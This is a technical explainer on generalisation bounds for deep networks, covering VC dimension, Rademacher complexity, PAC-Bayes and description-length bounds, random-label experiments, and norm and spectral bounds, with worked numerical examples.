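# Capacity-based generalisation bounds for deep networks and what they leave out about training

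## What does a generalisation bound promise?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a machine-learning model can do on new data than on its training data. Such theorems belong to statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970 and Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of "probably approximately correct" learning. Deep networks have renewed interest in these theorems. A deep network is a function built from many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Deep networks often have far more weights than training examples, and they can fit even noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict well. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning* that most classic statistics texts warn against fitting noisy data this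 closely.

Many attempts to explain why deep networks generalise rely on capacity, meaning either how many different functions a network could compute or how complicated the trained network is. A capacity-based bound holds however the weights were found. This generality makes it a strong theorem but also limits what it can explain. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and some predict well while others predict badly. Because the bound doesn't depend on how the weights were found, it gives no information about which of these settings training will reach.

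### Risk and the gap

Take a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. A developer trains it on 1,000 labelled photographs and finds that it mislabels 20 of them. Its *empirical risk*, the average loss on the training sample, is 2 per cent (the loss here is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one). Suppose the program would mislabel 5 per cent of all further photographs from the same source. That is its *population risk*, the expected loss on new data from the same distribution. The *generalisation gap* is the second figure minus the first: 3 percentage points. For a function $h$, examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a loss $\ell$,

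$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h,z_i),\qquad R(h)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h,z)],\qquad \text{gap}=R(h)-\hat R(h).$$

The developer can compute only $\hat R$. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on $R$ that holds except with a small probability $\delta$, which allows for a very unrepresentative sample. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the new photographs come from that distribution too, so it does not apply if next year's photographs come from a different camera. If the limit is no better than the trivial one, such as an error rate of at most 100 per cent, the bound is true but useless, and is called *vacuous*.

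### A function fixed in advance

The easy case is a function that somebody wrote down before the photographs arrived. Each photograph is then like an independent toss of a biased coin, with probability $R(h)$ of an error, and the average of many tosses settles near that probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives the rate. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big[R(h)-\hat R(h)>s\big]\le e^{-2ns^2}.$$

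Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives this in a few lines. Raise $e$ to a multiple of the gap, which turns a sum over examples into a product. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor. Then pick the multiple that makes the answer smallest. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

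$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 photographs and $\delta=0.01$, the extra term is 4.8 percentage points. The term does not depend on the complexity of $h$, so it is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a one-line rule, provided neither was chosen by looking at the sample.

### Why the argument fails after training

Training, however, uses the sample to choose the predictor. The extreme case is a lookup table that stores the 1,000 photographs with their labels and labels everything else "cat". Its empirical risk is zero, but if half of all new photographs show dogs, its population risk is about 50 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality would apply to any one such table written down beforehand, but it does not apply to a table built from the sample.

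In the doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) locates the error by asking which samples are misleading. For each fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that misleading samples are rare. But different functions can have different misleading samples, and the inequality doesn't rule out the worst case, in which every sample is misleading about the function that training picks using that sample.

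Photographs held out from training are independent of the trained function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them, and 1,000 of them give a certificate good to 4.8 points. This would be nearly enough if a certificate were the only goal, though labelled data cost money and the held-out photographs could have been used for training. Nagarajan objects that held-out data explain nothing, because using them to explain the model's success on unseen data is circular. An explanation should use no more information than the training procedure had.

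### The step at which the algorithm drops out

Suppose that training always returns some member of a *hypothesis class* $\mathcal H$, a set of functions fixed before the data arrive, such as everything a given architecture can compute. Write $h_S$ for the function that training returns on sample $S$. Whatever it is, its gap cannot exceed the largest gap in the class:

$$R(h_S)-\hat R(h_S)\;\le\;\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big[R(h)-\hat R(h)\big].$$

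The training procedure affects only the left-hand side, through $h_S$. Replacing gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce the loss, with another method changes $h_S$ but not the supremum on the right, which depends only on the class, the sample and the distribution. Every procedure that returns members of $\mathcal H$ therefore gets the same guarantee, even one designed to find the member with the worst gap. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this supremum "the key point" because it keeps the statement valid when the choice of $h_S$ depends on the data.

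What remains is counting. If the class has $M$ functions, there are $M$ ways for the sample to mislead, and the probability that at least one of them occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the *union bound*. The sum is at most $Me^{-2ns^2}$, and solving for $s$ as before gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $h$ in the class at once,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

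A guarantee that covers the whole class at once like this is called *uniform convergence*. It weakens slowly as $M$ grows, because $M$ enters through its logarithm. Choosing among a million functions raises the 4.8 points in the example to 9.6. Alquier attributes the $\ln M$ term to having to learn which of the $M$ functions is best. The guarantee remains useful as long as $M$ is much smaller than $e^n$, but for networks $M$ is not that small. A network with $p$ 32-bit weights belongs to a finite class, so the theorem applies, but $M=2^{32p}$, and with 1,000 photographs the extra term passes 100 per cent at 90 weights.

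When some function in the class labels everything correctly and training returns one that makes no mistakes on the sample, Zhao gives a sharper bound, $R(h)\le(\ln M+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. A function with true error $\varepsilon$ labels all $n$ examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, and applying the union bound over the class gives the result. For a million functions, the bound falls from 9.6 per cent to 1.8. The theorem requires the training procedure to find a perfect fit, but it holds whichever perfect fit the procedure finds.

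### Infinite classes

With real-valued weights $M$ is infinite, so theorists instead count the ways in which a class can label a finite set of points. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points under all eight labellings, but no set of four points under all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension is not the number of parameters. Zhao's counterexample, the rule that labels a number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$, has a single parameter, $a$, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any pattern on well-chosen points. Once the sample size $n$ exceeds the VC dimension $k$, the number of achievable labellings stops doubling with each new point and stays below $(en/k)^k$, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma. The logarithm of that number can then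 replace $\ln M$. The best bound of this type limits the gap to a constant times $\sqrt{(k+\ln(1/\delta))/n}$.

*Rademacher complexity* measures richness on the actual sample. Attach a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus with equal probability, to each example, and ask how well the best function in the class can make its losses line up with the signs:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h,z_i)\Big].$$

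The general bound, in the form that Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, state it, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ in the class satisfies, for losses between 0 and 1,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, then for any draw of the signs, some function in it errs exactly on the examples with positive signs. Half the signs are positive on average, so $\mathrm{Rad}_S=1/2$, the doubled term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, so they are at or near this extreme.

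A third ingredient is the classifier's confidence. Its *margin* on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Margin bounds count an example as an error unless its margin reaches some threshold $\gamma$, but they also divide the complexity term by $\gamma$, so a network that fits its data with large margins gets a tighter bound. Nagarajan points out that multiplying the last layer's weights by a thousand multiplies every margin by a thousand without changing any prediction. Margins are therefore meaningful only after dividing out the scale of the weights, which can be measured, for example, by spectral norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

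### Unequal shares and short descriptions

The union bound above splits the failure probability $\delta$ equally, with $\delta/M$ for each function. Before seeing the data, we can instead fix weights $P(h)\ge 0$ that sum to at most 1 and allow function $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. The total is still at most $\delta$. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, proves this in three lines and remarks that $P$, though called a *prior*, need not express anybody's beliefs. The term $\ln M$ becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$, so each function has its own limit, and the class may be countably infinite.

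A code for models is a ready source of such weights. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a result called Kraft's inequality makes the numbers $2^{-L(h)}$ sum to at most 1, where $L(h)$ is the length in bits of the codeword for $h$. Setting $P(h)=2^{-L(h)}$ gives the *description-length* bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model with an $L$-bit code satisfies

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

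An ordinary compressed file can serve as the code after a small correction. Under the conversion in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), a file of $L$ bits needs about $2\log_2 L+1$ more bits to become a valid codeword, or about 16 more for a 200-bit file. The extra term in the bound reaches 100 per cent when $L$ is about 2.9 bits per training example. A classifier that fits all 1,000 photographs must therefore compress to under 360 bytes for the theorem to give an error limit below 100 per cent. At 200 bits, the limit is 27 per cent.

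*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) identifies this as the point where guarantees stop depending on the class alone. A simple member of a vast class can now have a tight bound. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues from this that a network can be allowed to express almost anything, provided the solution it ends up with is compressible. To compute a bound, one trains the network with any optimiser, measures the training error and the size of the stored file, and substitutes both into the formula. The prior need not match the truth or anything the training procedure uses, and a poor prior only loosens the bound. However, it must be fixed before the data are seen. Otherwise one could assign a one-bit codeword to whatever training had produced, and the theorem would be false.

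### Distributions over models

The weighted union bound still has a weakness. It treats a thousand nearly identical functions as a thousand separate risks, and it has no purchase at all on a continuum of weights, where any single setting has probability zero. A *PAC-Bayes bound* deals with both problems by replacing the single trained model with a distribution $Q$ over models, from which one draws at random to make predictions. $Q$ may depend on the data. The prior $P$ may not. A standard form, due to Catoni and given by Leroux and colleagues, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all $Q$, with a positive number $\lambda$ fixed in advance and losses between 0 and 1:

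$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the average under $Q$ of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$. It is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as the data pull $Q$ away from it. At the best value of $\lambda$ the last two terms collapse to $\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/(2n)}$, which is the earlier formula with the divergence where $\ln M$ or $L\ln 2$ used to be. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) introduces the method through just this substitution. (The best $\lambda$ depends on the data, so strictly one has to pay a little extra to search for it.)

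If $Q$ sits entirely on one model $h$ of a countable class, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$ and the theorem reduces to the weighted union bound. Spreading $Q$ over several models can lower the divergence. Suppose a million models have equal prior weight and a thousand of them fit the data equally well. The divergence is $\ln 10^6$, about 13.8, if $Q$ picks one of the thousand, and $\ln 10^3$, about 6.9, if $Q$ is spread evenly over them all. However, the theorem bounds the average risk of a model drawn at random from $Q$, while most people use a single deterministic network. Extending the guarantee to that network requires a further argument that small random changes to its weights barely alter its outputs.

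### Three kinds of bound

These inequalities differ in the information about training they require. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) classifies the literature on this basis, and a slightly simplified version of its scheme is enough here.

Some bounds depend on the function class and not on which function training selects from it. The finite-class and VC bounds are examples, as is the Rademacher bound, although it also depends on the sample. Each of these bounds limits the gap between training error and expected error by the same amount for every function in the class, so the training procedure matters only through the choice of class. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore fault the VC bound for not reflecting differences between optimisers, except where a technique restricts the class itself.

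Other bounds depend on properties of the final weights, such as their compressed size, their norms, the margins they achieve or their distance from a prior. The description-length bound and the usual PAC-Bayes bounds for networks are of this kind. These bounds vary from one trained network to another. But the same weights give the same bound however they were found, so a better optimiser can tighten the bound only by finding different weights.

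Other bounds use the training procedure itself. Some rest on algorithmic stability (how little the output changes when one training example is replaced), and others cover only the region of weights that a training run visits. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of why the procedure matters, using a "training procedure" that ignores its data and always returns the same function. Someone who knows this can apply Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed function and get a bound of 4.8 points, but someone who knows only the class, the sample and the returned function has to allow for the possibility that the function was chosen because it fits the sample.

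Gastpar and colleagues turn that observation into a theorem about the first two kinds. Their argument uses a class of VC dimension $d$, a set of $d$ points that the class can label in every way, and a sample of at most $d/2$ of those points. In the first case, the procedure favours a function $h$ that happens to be exactly right, and the population risk is zero. In the second, the procedure picks at random among all the functions that fit the sample. At least half the points are unseen and it mislabels about half of those, so the population risk is roughly a quarter or more. The sample and the returned function can be identical in both cases, so a formula that takes only those two inputs gives the same number for both and must be off by about an eighth in at least one. A valid upper bound must hold in the second case, so it is loose in the first.

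That result concerns tightness across all procedures and all data distributions, which is a demanding standard. It does not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on particular photographs, and Gastpar and colleagues concede that one may reasonably not care about uniform tightness when one can compute the bound and check its value. They also prove that if a procedure learns certain families of functions well, its risk cannot be estimated accurately on every distribution. Knowing the procedure is therefore not enough by itself, and assumptions about the data may be needed as well.

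### What the first two kinds leave open

An *interpolating solution* is a setting of the weights that fits every training example. A network with more weights than it needs usually has a great many. *Optimisation dynamics* means the path the weights take in training, which depends on where they start, the update rule, the step size, the batch size (the number of examples in each update) and the stopping time. *Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others, without an explicit penalty favouring them. Bartlett and colleagues describe it as a bias that "breaks the equivalence" among the interpolating solutions.

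The complaint against capacity-based bounds is that they don't determine which function training will return. Each bound has the form that, for every function in the class, if the function has a given empirical risk and complexity, then its population risk is at most a certain value. These theorems are correct, but they apply to every function in the class, whether or not training would find it. For example, the lookup table and a 200-bit classifier with no training errors both interpolate the 1,000 photographs. The description-length bound is vacuous for the table and gives 27 per cent for the classifier. It holds for both, and would still hold if training produced the table every time.

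How much this matters depends on what the bound is for. In Wilson's view, a compressible network with low training error has its guarantee, and the proof does not depend on which optimiser was used. Nagarajan acknowledges that work in this style typically does not explain why gradient descent finds low-complexity weights, and leaves that question to optimisation theory. That is enough for certifying a finished network, but not for predicting whether training will produce a network that can be certified, because that depends on the training run.

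## Why does VC dimension fail to explain deep networks?

The VC bound on the generalisation gap, roughly $\sqrt{k/n}$ for VC dimension $k$ and $n$ training examples, is informative only if $k$ is well below $n$. For most deep networks, $k$ is far above $n$. Experiments from 2016 with randomly labelled images also ruled out a large family of finer measures of the same function class as alternatives to VC dimension.

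### The VC dimension of a ReLU network

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, settled the VC dimension of such networks almost completely. Let $d(W,L)$ be the largest VC dimension of any ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers. Then there are constants $c$ and $C$ such that

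$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\;\le\;d(W,L)\;\le\;C\,WL\log W.$$

For any realistic depth, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. The lower bound holds for at least one architecture of each size, not for all of them. It still shows that a network's VC dimension can be much larger than its number of weights, and that the excess grows with depth.

In the proof of the lower bound, the extra capacity comes from storing many labels in the binary digits of a single weight. The labels form a table with $N$ rows and $m$ columns, filled arbitrarily with zeros and ones. The input specifies a row and a column, and the network has to output that entry. Each weight stores one row, so the row 0110 becomes the binary fraction 0.0110. The first layer selects the weight for the right row, and the later layers strip off its digits, several at a time, until they reach the right column. Every such table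 corresponds to some choice of the $N$ weights, so the network can label all $Nm$ points in every possible way. Extra layers let the network extract more digits from each weight, so each weight can account for more labels. The number of labels per weight, $m$, can be as large as order $L\log(W/L)$.

The upper bound comes from counting how many labellings of a fixed sample the network can produce as its weights vary. For each example, each hidden unit is either on or off. The first layer's on–off patterns divide the space of weights into regions, which each later layer subdivides. Within a final region, the output on each example is a polynomial in the weights, and Warren's lemma limits how many sign patterns a set of polynomials can have. Each layer multiplies the count by a factor whose exponent is the number of weights up to and including that layer, so a first-layer weight is counted $L$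 times in the total exponent and a last-layer weight only once. Bartlett and colleagues take this to suggest that weights near the input add more to the VC dimension.

Similar results now exist for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound of order $LW\log(TW)$ for inputs of $T$ tokens, with a nearly matching lower bound. The theorem covers a simplified "hard" attention, in which each position draws only on the positions that score highest for it. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with the softmax attention real models use, the VC dimension of a given architecture grows no faster than the fourth power of the input length.

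### A worked example

For example, a network might sort images of handwritten digits into two groups, 0–4 and 5–9. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the network has two hidden layers of 512 units and one output. Its three layers have 401,920, 262,656 and 513 weights, including one bias per unit, for a total of 665,089. MNIST, the standard collection of such images, has 60,000 for training.

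Suppose, generously, that the VC dimension equals the number of weights. Then $k/n$ is about 11, and even with a constant of 1 in front of the square root, the bound limits the gap to 333 percentage points. The full formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives an upper bound of 30.7 million on this network's VC dimension, which raises the limit to about 2,260 points.

The true VC dimension is also large. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, proved that a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units can fit any labels on any 65,536 distinct points. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If all the images are distinct, some setting of the weights labels every training image correctly and gets at least 5,536 of the test images wrong. The VC bound has to hold for that setting as well as for the one that training finds.

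Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks of this kind on 55,000 MNIST images. A network with one hidden layer of 600 units had a test error of 1.8 per cent, and the best known upper bound on its VC dimension was 26 million. With two hidden layers of 1,200 units, the test error was 1.5 per cent and the upper bound was 187 million. Both VC figures are orders of magnitude too large to give a useful generalisation bound from 55,000 images, and the figure is seven times higher for the larger network even though its test error is slightly lower.

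### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in standard image datasets with a random one, so that there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. They then trained the usual networks in the usual way.

Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks. They used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation, meaning without any added device for limiting complexity. Every network in the table reached 100 per cent training accuracy on the true labels.

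| Network | Weights (millions) | Test accuracy, true labels (%) | Training accuracy, random labels (%) | Test accuracy, random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1.65 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1.74 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1.21 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

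Guessing gets 10 per cent on this test, so the networks in the last column learned nothing that carries over to new images. Yet they fitted the training set almost perfectly, with the same step sizes and other settings as before. The loss took longer to start falling, then fell quickly. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay, says training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long overall.

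Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks still fitted all the training labels, and their test error rose steadily with the fraction, up to the 90 per cent expected from random guessing. A network can evidently learn the real pattern from the correct labels and memorise the wrong ones in the same run. In other tests they changed the images instead. They applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. Training error again fell to zero. With shuffled or noise images, the loss started to fall sooner than with random labels, perhaps because such images differ more from one another than photographs of similar things do.

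The result largely held at scale. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and a full-sized Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels, although nobody had tuned it for them. Its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested regularisation, which was the standard explanation of how a model with too many parameters avoids overfitting. They switched data augmentation (training on cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and dropout (blanking out random units during training) on and off. Without augmentation and weight decay, the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent with all three methods off, but that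 is still about 600 times better than guessing. Regularisation also did not reliably prevent memorising. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels, although AlexNet on CIFAR-10 failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. The paper concludes that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error.

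They add a short proof that memorising takes few weights. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions:

1. Choose a direction $a$, which takes $d$ weights, so that the projections $x_i=\langle a,z_i\rangle$ of the data points $z_i$ are all different, and number the points in increasing order of $x_i$.
2. Give the network $n$ hidden units with thresholds $b_j$ interleaved with the projections, so that $b_1<x_1<b_2<x_2<\dots<b_n<x_n$. The output is $\sum_j w_j\max(x-b_j,0)$.
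3. Unit $j$ is now off for every point before the $j$th. The first point depends on $w_1$ alone, the second on $w_1$ and $w_2$, and so on, so one can choose the output weights one at a time to match each label in turn.

For the 60,000 MNIST images this comes to 120,784 weights, less than a fifth of the number in the worked example's network. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments show that ordinary training finds such weights.

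### What follows from the random labels

These experiments show that VC theory fails even when applied only to the functions that training can reach, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains. Before the experiments, it was reasonable to think that these functions might be a small and simple part of what an architecture can express, despite its enormous VC dimension. But if they were simple, training error and test error would have to be close on any data, including data with random labels. Test error on random labels is 90 per cent whatever the training method, so training error would also have had to be near 90 per cent, whereas in the experiments it was zero.

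The argument applies to any valid upper bound on the gap that is computed from the architecture, the training procedure, the images and the sample size, but not the labels. With random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least 90 points (except with the small probability $\delta$). The bound is the same with the true labels, because none of its inputs have changed, but the actual gap is then about 14 points. Bounds based on VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity of the whole class, or uniform stability (a worst-case form of algorithmic stability) all have this problem. The argument does not strictly apply to a measure that includes the number of training steps, because that number depends on the labels, with random labels taking more steps to fit.

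A bound that depends on the trained weights can distinguish true labels from random ones, because different labels lead to different weights. Dziugaite and Roy trained the same 600-unit architecture on true labels for 20 passes through the data, and on random labels for 120. The VC figure is 26 million in both cases, although the test error is 1.8 per cent with true labels and 50.8 per cent with random ones. Their PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a version of the network with randomly perturbed weights, is 16.1 per cent for true labels and 135 per cent for random ones. The first bound is loose, since the perturbed network's test error is about 3.4 per cent, but it is still a meaningful guarantee. The second exceeds 100 per cent and is therefore vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

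*The paper that killed deep learning theory* goes too far when it argues that, because networks generalise without explicit regularisation, explanations based on weight norms cannot work. Training can still produce small norms without a penalty on them. Nagarajan notes that norms might be relatively small after training on clean labels and large after training on noisy labels, which is the kind of difference that norm-based bounds try to exploit.

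Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, point out that decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no splits, memorise random data and generalise on real data, like neural networks. Nobody finds this mysterious, because fitting random labels takes a bigger tree than fitting real ones, even though the class of all trees is the same in both cases.

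### What VC theory does establish

The experiments are consistent with VC theory, whose guarantee has to hold for every distribution of data, including images with random labels. For that distribution, a limit of 90 points or more is correct. A VC bound for these networks is vacuous because it has to cover the worst case, and for networks this large the worst case does occur. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the matching negative result that when the VC dimension is too large for the sample, generalisation should fail on at least certain distributions. VC dimension contains no information about photographs, so it cannot determine whether correctly labelled ones are among those distributions. As Sterkenburg and colleagues put it, a simple class is necessary for a guarantee, but a model can generalise without one.

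*Deep Networks as Logical Circuits* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It attributes most of the looseness of VC bounds to missing assumptions about the data and very little to the counting itself. Its own measure is also a VC-type count, but is meant for the networks that gradient descent reaches on well-behaved data. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude smaller, though they hold only when the data are well behaved.

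For a fixed architecture the VC bound also shrinks as data accumulate. In the explicit form that *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives, for error rates and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{k\,(\ln(2n/k)+1)+\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A linear classifier on the 784 pixels has VC dimension 785. With 60,000 images and $\delta=0.01$, the formula limits its gap to 28 points, which is loose but still informative. For the network in the worked example, again generously assuming $k=W$, the limit drops below 100 points at about 1.8 million images and reaches 10 points at about 560 million.

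But people rarely hold the architecture fixed while the data grow. They tend to choose networks large enough to reach zero training error easily, which limits how small any bound of this type can be. Suppose that 10 per cent of the labels are unpredictable errors. Even the best possible predictor is then wrong on 10 per cent of new examples. A network that fits its whole training sample therefore has a gap of at least 10 points between training and test error, however large the sample is, and any valid bound on the gap that covers such a network must be at least as large.

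## How do norm and spectral bounds work?

Norm bounds depend on the trained weights, and measure how large they are instead of how many there are. The idea comes from linear classifiers, which score an input $x$ by the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. Suppose that the weight vector $w$ has length at most $M$ and every input has length at most $B$. The Rademacher complexity of the scores is then

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|\le M}w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i=\frac Mn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}.$$

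The equality holds because the best $w$ points in the direction of the signed sum. That sum is a random walk with $n$ steps of length at most $B$, and on average it ends no more than $B\sqrt n$ from its start. With a margin threshold $\gamma$, the complexity term is a constant times $MB/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, which does not depend on the number of weights.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Peter Bartlett extended this idea to neural networks in the 1990s. The title of his 1998 journal paper ends with its main conclusion, that "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". He measured the size of the weights by summing the absolute values of those coming into each unit. If that sum and the depth stay fixed, the guarantee does not get worse as the network gets wider.

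Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, asked which other norms have this property in ReLU networks. One of them is the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For a network with $d$ layers and weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_d$, their bound on the Rademacher complexity is of order

$$\frac{B\,2^d\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

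The proof peels off one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the bound by its Frobenius norm and by a factor of 2, which comes from removing the ReLU. The width does not appear in the bound, but the factor $2^d$ for a network of depth $d$ makes the bound useless for very deep networks even if every norm is 1.

Limiting the product of the layers' norms does not limit what a network of three or more layers can compute if we measure only the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights and leave the width unlimited. If we replace a hidden unit with $H$ identical copies and add a unit that averages them using $H$ weights of $1/H$ each, the network computes the same function, but the averaging unit's weights have length only $1/\sqrt H$. With enough copies, the product can be as small as we like. Bartlett's measure does not have this problem, because the absolute values of the $H$ weights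 always sum to 1.

The same paper introduced the *path norm*. A path runs from an input through one unit in each layer to the output. Multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path, then add up the products:

$$\phi(w)=\sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{e\in\text{path}}|w_e|.$$

For example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and −2 and outgoing weight 3. The second has incoming weights 4 and 0 and outgoing weight −1. The four paths contribute 3, 6, 4 and 0, so the path norm is 13. A large weight into a unit adds little to the path norm if the weights out of it are small, which is sensible because the unit then has little effect on the output. The path norm also stays at 13 if we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. In a ReLU network this does not change the function,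 though it can greatly change the sum of squared weights. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro bound the Rademacher complexity by $2^d\phi\,x_{\max}\sqrt{\ln(2D)/n}$, which still contains the factor $2^d$. Here $D$ is the number of inputs and $x_{\max}$ is the largest input value.

### The spectral bound, step by step

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, avoided this factor by multiplying only the spectral norms $\|W_i\|_2$ across layers. Their theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ReLU network $f$ and every margin threshold $\gamma>0$ satisfy

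$$R(f)\le\hat R_\gamma(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{\gamma n}\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\left(\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{\|W_i-M_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

$\hat R_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, and $\tilde O$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The matrix $X$ contains the training inputs, so $\|X\|_F/n$ is at most $B/\sqrt n$. The $(2,1)$ norm is the sum, over the units in a layer, of the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights. The $M_i$ are *reference matrices*, which must not depend on the data. They can be zero, or they can be the random initial weights, in which case the formula measures how far each layer has moved from initialisation. For a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, the paper suggests the identity matrix.

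The proof starts by bounding how much each layer can enlarge an error. If two vectors enter a layer a distance $e$ apart, they leave it at most $\|W_i\|_2\,e$ apart, and a ReLU never increases the distance between vectors. In a network of five layers, each with spectral norm 2, an error introduced after the first layer passes through four more and grows at most 16-fold by the output. The product of all the spectral norms limits how sensitive the whole network is to its input. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026), which builds on the same line of work, calls this product the network's global Lipschitz constant.

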